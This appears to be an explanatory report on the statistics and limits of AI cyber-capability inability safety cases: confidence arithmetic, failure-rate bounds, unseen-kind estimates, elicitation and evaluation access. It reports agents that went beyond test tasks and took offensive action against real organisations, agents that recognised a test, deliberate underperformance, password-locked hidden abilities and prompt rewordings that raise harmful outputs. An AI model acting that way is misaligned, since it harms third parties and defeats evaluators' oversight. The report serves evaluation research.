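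But these curves describe averages, and the premise fails if the model can carry out even one harder attack. The Gemini model failed four easy challenges and still solved a hard one. Suppose a model has failed the easiest attack, and there are 50 harder ones, each with an independent 2% chance of being one it can carry out. The chance that it can carry out at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. As the number of harder attacks grows, the premise needs a closer link between what humans find difficult and what the model finds difficult.

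Studies outside cybersecurity suggest that the link is loose:

- *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. They generally did better on items that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers inspected these items and could not find a single explanation.
- *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists had considered demanding, but were weak at counting zeros, which is less demanding for people.
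- *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured how hard problems were for people and for models, and found that the two diverged as a model did more reasoning. If this holds for hacking, human ratings of difficulty will become a worse guide as models spend longer thinking.

Word puzzles and counting zeros are very different from hacking, so these results don't show how often the premise fails in cybersecurity. AISI's simulated networks provide some evidence on that. On a simulated company network, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the same computing budget. The best single run completed 22 of 32 steps. On a simulated industrial control system, the models' performance remained limited. A developer who had tested only the industrial system would have seriously underestimated these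 models.

The easiest risk model also depends on who the attacker is. A model could be excellent at spotting flaws in code but very bad at guiding a beginner through using them. It would fail at the template's example risk model but could still be very useful to an expert. Testing with novices first therefore does not always test the least demanding route to harm.

The premise could have given the branch on novel attacks some support of its own, because a model that can't carry out the simplest known attacks is unlikely to invent better ones. This is real evidence of inability for a weak model, but it gets weaker as models improve. The AI Security Institute accepts that confidence in the whole argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, and expects more capable models to need arguments about safeguards as well.

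### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to assess how confident anyone could be in the novel branch. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which developers build the case for safety, search for defeaters, and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it.

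Feakins and colleagues criticise Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, without an argument to connect them. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument, with invented details. In it, the developer detects any novel attack within one day, updates the safety case within five more, and takes the model offline within another, seven days in all. The argument also includes a separate claim that a novel attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm in that time, because no past novel attack did so in the seven days after its detection.

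That last step is weak because it uses past attacks to predict the damage from attacks that by definition don't resemble them, and because it leaves out any harm done before detection.

The seven-day claim has seven components: three claims about the developer's speed, three side-claims about the evidence for them, and one saying that no delays occur between the steps. If these are independent and all necessary, the confidence values multiply, as the chances do in an attack chain. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative values. Six of them give

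0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22,

and with the seventh the result is about 0.2. A more cautious method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts instead. The doubts in these six components come to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident that, for example, executives would shut down a profitable model. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of a full safety case.

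The 0.2 is not an estimate for any real developer. The calculation also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because each extra step they spell out lowers the result. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim could raise the result. But the same arithmetic applies to any long argument in which every step is necessary.

It is also unclear where credible values would come from. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play the role of experts and estimate how likely each of the template's defeaters was to hold. The panel put the probability that harm would occur faster than monitoring could catch it at 71%, and the probability that developers would be reluctant to carry out a shutdown at 67%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this shows only that the method is consistent, not that it is accurate. The panel had done well on 100 forecasting questions, but those had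 known outcomes to check against, unlike the defeaters.

If a developer can't be sure of detecting novel attacks, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, including how likely and how severe the harm would be. This is difficult because nobody can say what the attacks would be, which is why the developer turned to monitoring. Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum and suggest that developers might instead argue that the systems under attack could withstand the harm and recover.

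In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues still found quantification useful because it forced them to look for weak points in the argument.

### A real inability case under review

In 2026 Barrett led a review of an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model did not have both.

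*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Both were accidents, but they show that someone with the right access can cause great damage with a single change. They challenge the claim that stealth is necessary, just as an unlisted attack method challenges a bottleneck argument.

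The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They declined to quantify this support because the values would be subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests represented reality. Google DeepMind had published its argument and listed some of the argument's weaknesses, which made this criticism possible.

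### Criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the practice. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly start the safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision the developer has already made. They want developers to record hazards and reduce risks from the start, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data.

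Filtering the training data may give a developer a reason other than test results to believe that a model lacks some specialised knowledge. But it is harder to see what a developer could remove to stop a model from hacking without also making it worse at ordinary programming.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different worry, reported in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. He expects people writing a safety case to look for reasons why the model is safe. Joshua Clymer replies that writing one makes researchers think more clearly, for instance about problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants developers to do.

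Barrett and colleagues accept that whoever writes a safety case will be biased, and propose appointing challengers to look for flaws in it, as a prosecutor does in court. The Gemini review shows that outsiders can do this, although it took six people about a day a week for three months. A company preparing to release a model may not want to wait that long.

Even a good review matters only if the developer would act on a bad result. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, doubts that competing companies would pause if they could not show that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low. That standard is much higher than the cyber template's, but one of Greenblatt's concerns applies to both. Researchers may be building tests that would support a safety case if the model failed them, but would not change anyone's plans if the model showed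 the dangerous capability.

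## Estimating what the tests have not found

Barrett and colleagues had only illustrative confidence values for their calculation. Failed tests can supply at least one number based on data, an upper limit on the model's success rate. Statisticians can calculate this limit even when nobody has seen a success, because a model that often succeeds is unlikely to fail many times in a row.

### The rule of three

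Suppose a model tries to break into a practice network 50 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is only 0.5% if p is 10%, but 61% if p is 1%.

The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing nothing but failures falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

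After n failures, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule gives 6% for 50 trials and 1% for 300.

Evaluators who always calculate the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 5.8%, because a probability for one particular model also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing.

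Rates far below the limit can still be dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all 50 trials about 95% of the time, since 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. But in 1,000 attempts it would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. An attacker who automates the work may well make 1,000 attempts.

To keep that attacker's chance of even one success to 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005% or less. Testers would need to see roughly 58,000 failures in a row to set the limit that low. In general, they need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

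### How fast the testing grows

Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

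Butler and Finelli also looked at whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

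Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). This is 50% when the two periods are equal, so the observer needs to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

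If we count attempts instead of hours, a model that has failed 50 times has a probability of 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 5%, of also failing the next 1,000. The observer should therefore be about 95% sure of at least one success in those 1,000 attempts. This figure is high because an observer who knows nothing considers high success rates plausible. An evaluator with good reasons to expect failure would get a much lower figure, but most of the reassurance would then come from those reasons rather than the 50 tests.

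A good track record justifies only limited confidence in the next result. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has worked all n times that people have used it, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of it working next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A developer whose first eight negative findings all held up could therefore be 90% confident in the ninth, but only if the ninth model was similar to the earlier ones.

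The same arithmetic applies to automated vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimates that they would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The lower end of the range follows from the rule of three. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a benchmark from RAND's work of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To bring the upper limit on its death rate down to that benchmark, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

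According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Unlike aircraft engineers, people who test AI models rarely need to rule out a one-in-a-billion event, and they can run many copies of a model at once. If a hacking puzzle takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies could complete 58,000 attempts in about ten hours. But the same number of attempts at a week-long operation against a simulated company would take 1,000 copies more than a year. Large samples are therefore easiest to collect on short, separate tasks, which provide the least evidence about whether a model could complete a whole attack.

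### Making rare events more common

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare outcomes without so many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When they took only the answer produced by choosing the most likely next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

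Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and corrects for the change. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then divided each answer's weight by the number of times likelier the alteration had made it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the alteration has made each of these 1,000 times likelier. The estimate for the original model is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

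*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by adjusting a model's weights. The two models tested were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates were also rough. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

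Both methods take the prompt as fixed. They also need the altered model to produce the event in most of the ways the original could, or the estimate can be badly wrong. Angell and colleagues also measured how often models gave harmful answers, which depends mostly on propensity. Nobody in these studies tried to make a model better at hacking, so the studies don't show that the technique would reveal a rare ability to complete a difficult attack.

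### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

A success rate doesn't show how many different ways of succeeding the tests have missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. They estimate this from the rarest species in their sample.

Suppose a model never completes an attack, but testers record 200 occasions when it gets partway. They sort these findings by method into 60 kinds, of which 24 appear only once and 12 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of findings:

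24 ÷ 200 = 12%.

If the testers picked one of their 200 findings at random and set it aside, there would be a 12% chance that its kind did not appear among the other 199. The next finding should have nearly the same chance of being a new kind.

An estimate called Chao1 gives the total number of kinds, seen and unseen. If S is the number of kinds seen, n the number of findings, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of kinds seen once and twice, then

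Chao1 = S + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 60 + (199 ÷ 200) × 24² ÷ 24 ≈ 84.

So the testers have probably missed at least 24 kinds. Chao1 estimates only a lower bound, because there may be many extremely rare kinds that do not appear in the sample.

The 12% is also uncertain because there are so few findings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds however common or rare the different kinds are, as long as the findings are independent. For 200 findings and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points either way, so the true chance could be as high as 48%. The error will usually be smaller, but testers would need more than 10,000 findings to guarantee an error below 5 points.

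### Counting paths through a program

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods from ecology to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find flaws. The paper treated each input as an insect and its path through the program's code as its species. An input that crashed the program counted as a separate species.

This choice makes it possible to learn something from a search that finds no flaws. Any input that revealed the first crash would belong to a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on a program that reads images:

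| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million | 97.9% |

The program never crashed. After 24 hours, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of a crash at about 2 in 100 million per input. That is a tighter limit than 8 in 10 million, but it would not measure how much of the program the fuzzer had yet to explore. After 12 hours, more than a fifth of the paths were probably still undiscovered, which would matter to someone deciding whether to stop then.

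The estimated totals were less steady than they appear in the table. The Chao1 formula gives about 6,370 paths from the data at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total. Across six programs and 8.2 months of running time, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer ran longer.

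One forecast was much too low. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached something new, so one discovery can quickly lead to many more, but the formulas assume that each draw does not depend on the results of earlier draws.

Other software researchers want stronger evidence before they rely on these estimates. Before they had results, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) published a plan, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, to test 12 estimators on artificial programs whose true total is known. They also planned to regroup data from real programs into longer and shorter time periods, which should make little difference to a reliable estimate.

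Researchers have since applied similar estimates to language models, mostly to study how much a model's answers vary. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) asked a model the same question fifteen times and estimated how many new meanings would appear in further answers. Chao's method overestimated this number because it estimates how many meanings the model could ever produce, not just how many would appear in the next few answers. *SENECA* (2026) uses an estimate of the unseen share to detect wrong answers, assuming that a model varies its answers more when it is unsure.

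*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) is closer to a safety application. It extends Good–Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will encounter situations it has seen too rarely to handle reliably. It tests the method on a system that interprets sensor data. None of this work tries to rule out a dangerous capability.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may test a model on a few hundred queries before release and get only safe answers, but users will send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of those later queries would be.

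The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure this even when the behaviour never appears. For a fixed harmful sentence, for example, they can calculate it from the probability the model gives each successive word.

They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that the score of the worst of n queries rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

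| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank in size by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grew tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase.

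To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, which they compared with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts covered four of Anthropic's Claude models.

Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share was 86%. However, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it falsely reassures the developer.

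Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term, such as an essential ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

The method works well for questions that a model can answer in a sentence. For a long cyberattack, testers would have to run the whole attack many times to measure a single elicitation probability. If every run failed, they would have no scores to fit a line to.

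Angell and colleagues combined their sampling method with this kind of forecast. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they divided the set at random, so the two parts were bound to be alike.

### Repeated runs, repairs and labels

All these calculations treat tests as independent draws. Suppose the 50 failed attempts were ten attempts on each of five networks, and that a model which can break into a network nearly always succeeds within ten attempts. The testers then have five independent results, not 50, and the upper limit on the share of networks the model can break into is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Applying the rule of three to all 50 attempts would have given 6%.

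The model also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse it makes the program. The only way they see to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. An evaluator therefore can't simply add an earlier AI model's failures to the count for a new version, even if the developer calls the update minor.

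Estimates of unseen kinds also depend on how testers sort their findings, so the same model behaviour can produce very different estimates. In the example of 200 findings, the testers might group the 24 kinds seen once into 8 broader kinds, with three findings in each. No kind would then appear only once, and the estimated chance of a new kind would drop from 12% to zero. If they instead treated every finding as its own kind, the estimate would rise to 100%.

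An attack catalogue can give testers a shared set of categories, but they may still apply its labels differently. Software that sorts findings automatically would be more consistent, but not necessarily right. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that groups language models' errors into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, and its developers take this as a sign that the clusters reflect real variety. But more errors give the software more to divide up, so the correlation doesn't show that the clusters are the right ones.

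### Attackers who search

The most serious problem is that attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose one prompt in 100 always gets a model to produce a working exploit, and the other 99 never do. Testers who try 50 random prompts have a 61% chance of seeing only failures. They then report an upper limit of 5.8% on the average success rate, which is correct because the true average is 1%.

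An attacker who tries random prompts will need about 100 attempts to find one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt and share it with others. The testers' limit describes prompts in general, so it does not apply to an attacker who reuses one that works.

Angell and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They had a model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, with no attempt at trickery. When they asked Phi-4, one of the five open models, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most effective rewording, it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high. Trying 25 versions of a question takes a few minutes.

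Attackers can also learn from their failures. Yang and colleagues cite work in which one model repeatedly refines its prompts until another model complies. Like AFL after its first ten minutes, such a search can fail for a long time and then improve suddenly. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may.

Testers can search too, but then they no longer have a random sample to calculate a rate from. Jones and colleagues add that searching can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The first drawback is a small worry when attackers are also searching. The second means that an unsuccessful search doesn't show there was nothing to find.

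### Bounds that still hold

The statistics remain valid where nobody is searching. A developer might want to know how often an AI agent with an ordinary office task will break into a system it was not supposed to touch. If the developer samples 3,000 real tasks at random and the agent never does this, the upper limit is 0.1% per task, as long as the model and its users' tasks stay much the same. This limit is useful, although it applies to the agent's propensity to break in rather than its capability.

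For deliberate attacks, testers can count whole searches instead of single attempts. Suppose a developer hires ten expert teams, gives each a month to get a model to complete an attack, and all of them fail. If the teams worked independently, the upper limit on the share of such teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. With 50 teams it would be 5.8%. Because each team can search and adapt, these limits apply to attackers who do the same with similar skills, tools and time.

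The limits are weak because expert teams are expensive. Even if only 5.8% of such teams could succeed, 20 comparable groups of attackers would have a 70% chance of at least one success. Developers could replace the teams with AI agents and run thousands of searches, but copies of one agent would tend to overlook the same things, so the searches would not be independent.

Estimates of unseen kinds are more useful as a reason to continue testing than as a reason to stop. If many kinds of finding have appeared only once, the testers should expect more, but if hardly any have, it may only mean that their own method has little left to find. After a week, Böhme's fuzzer, AFL, had found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach in the image program. That figure covers only the inputs AFL could build from its starting files, and an attacker can write inputs outside that set.

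## When failing a test does not show inability

An upper limit calculated from failed tests applies only to the set-up in which the model failed. An attacker who writes a better prompt, adds a tool or lets the model work for longer may succeed much more often. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A developer who claims inability needs an upper bound, so must show, as the AI Security Institute's template requires, that the testers came close to the model's best performance. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out that performance.

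### Prompts and tools

A model can write commands, but it needs other software, which evaluators call scaffolding, to run them, return the results and keep track of what it has tried. Poor scaffolding makes a model look weaker than it is. For instance, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested scored 0% at intercepting network traffic partly because they had no tool for watching it.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a larger change on the company's private challenges. Success rates on the complex ones stayed near zero until newer models ran with better scaffolding. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, puts the later success rate on Irregular's hard challenges at roughly 60%. The models and the scaffolding improved together, so this figure can't show how much the scaffolding contributed. But a tester still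 using the old scaffolding might have recorded some of those successes as failures.

### The computing budget

Evaluators also limit how long an agent can work, usually by capping the tokens it can use in one attempt. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the range. Mythos Preview got further as its budget grew, right up to the 100-million limit, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with more tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in this test, up from 9.8 on a smaller budget.

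AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, adds that no model could complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose testers had run Mythos Preview 300 times with 10 million tokens per attempt. AISI's results suggest that every attempt would have failed, and the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 1%. That limit would have been correct for 10 million tokens, but with 100 million the model succeeded 30% of the time. The 300 short attempts would also have used up to 3 billion tokens, three times the maximum for AISI's ten attempts at 100 million.

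The token budget also matters in AISI's narrower cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they would reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. It also hides progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

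Attackers can afford budgets of this size. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The data analyst in the template's example has $1,000 to spend, enough for about 100 runs at the average cost.

Testers still have to decide when to stop raising the budget. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests looking at how the score changes with spending. Testers can report the score alone if it barely changes, but they need a measure that accounts for spending if it rises steeply. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra spending no longer helps a model solve harder tasks.

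Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. Testers can save money by choosing the budget that minimizes it. But that budget may be too small to support a negative finding, because an attacker who wants to get into one valuable network may be willing to pay for inefficient attempts.

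Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, testers who set a small budget are more likely to underestimate a model's ability to hack than its ability to give medical advice.

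### Further training

Better prompts and larger budgets leave the model unchanged, but testers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, to see whether it has abilities that prompts fail to bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* on models with abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

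On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, including some where the researchers had hidden it behind a different password.

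Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the researchers trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it did better than the weaker model but worse than it did with the password. Without good examples, they could often recover most of the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, but only if the model already made reasonable attempts. Testers may therefore struggle to bring out an ability that exceeds their own, because they can't provide good examples of it.

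These were small models of about 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning would add to today's leading models. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not measure gains from tools, or from training runs large enough to teach new skills.

A success after a lot of fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the skill. For an open-weight model, where the skill came from hardly matters, since attackers can download the model and do the same training. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. A developer who relies on such filtering should therefore also check how easily someone could fine-tune the model on the removed material.

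A model may also underperform deliberately, and in December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting this.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model, because the developer only lets them send prompts and read the outputs. They may also have very little time. AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

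| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activity and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

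Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with more access to miss fewer dangerous capabilities (false negatives). Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can more easily tell a refusal from a real failure. Those who can examine its internal activity can search for dangerous behaviour more effectively than with prompts alone. If the developer shares its own test results, outside evaluators can look for what the developer missed. With more time, evaluators can design tests for that particular model, fix the ones that don't work, and run them again.

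These reasons are plausible, but Charnock and colleagues based them on earlier research and company practice, and did not compare results for one model at all three levels of access. More access could also let an evaluator leak company secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let outsiders run some of these analyses without receiving the model's weights.

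The levels could also help people interpret a negative finding. Evaluators with only AL1 access can't fine-tune the model, so their finding doesn't rule out that the model would show the capability after a little training.

### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is at fault. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agents' work, which found refusals by the agents and faults in their tools. Either can lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI misconfigured the instructions for some runs, which led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. An agent that then gave up would have counted as a failure.

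Even when a test works properly, people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computer systems, and AISI warned against concluding from the failure that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Realism and containment

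Testers can make failures more informative by giving an agent everything a real attacker would have, but this can be dangerous. In its July 2026 evaluation, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally left internet access available in some tests, and that models then took offensive action in the real world.

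AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Tighter controls make failures harder to interpret. An agent may fail only because it couldn't download a program that any attacker could have given it. Testers can put likely programs and manuals on the test network in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need. Monitoring restricts the agent less, because it can leave the internet connection open and block only actions that go beyond the task. But if the monitor stops a run, testers should record that separately from a failure, since the agent might have succeeded.

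Evaluators can't let an agent use some realistic methods, however good the controls are. For example, attackers often get into a network by deceiving an employee, but an agent can't try this on strangers during a test. Evaluators can use actors or simulated employees instead, but these may respond differently from real employees. An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, which it had placed in a closed test environment, identified AISI by name despite countermeasures. If an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, its results may overstate or understate what it would do elsewhere.

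### Why findings go out of date

Even a careful finding of inability becomes outdated as people write better prompts and build better scaffolding. Tokens also get cheaper, so an attack that was once too expensive may become affordable without any change to the model.

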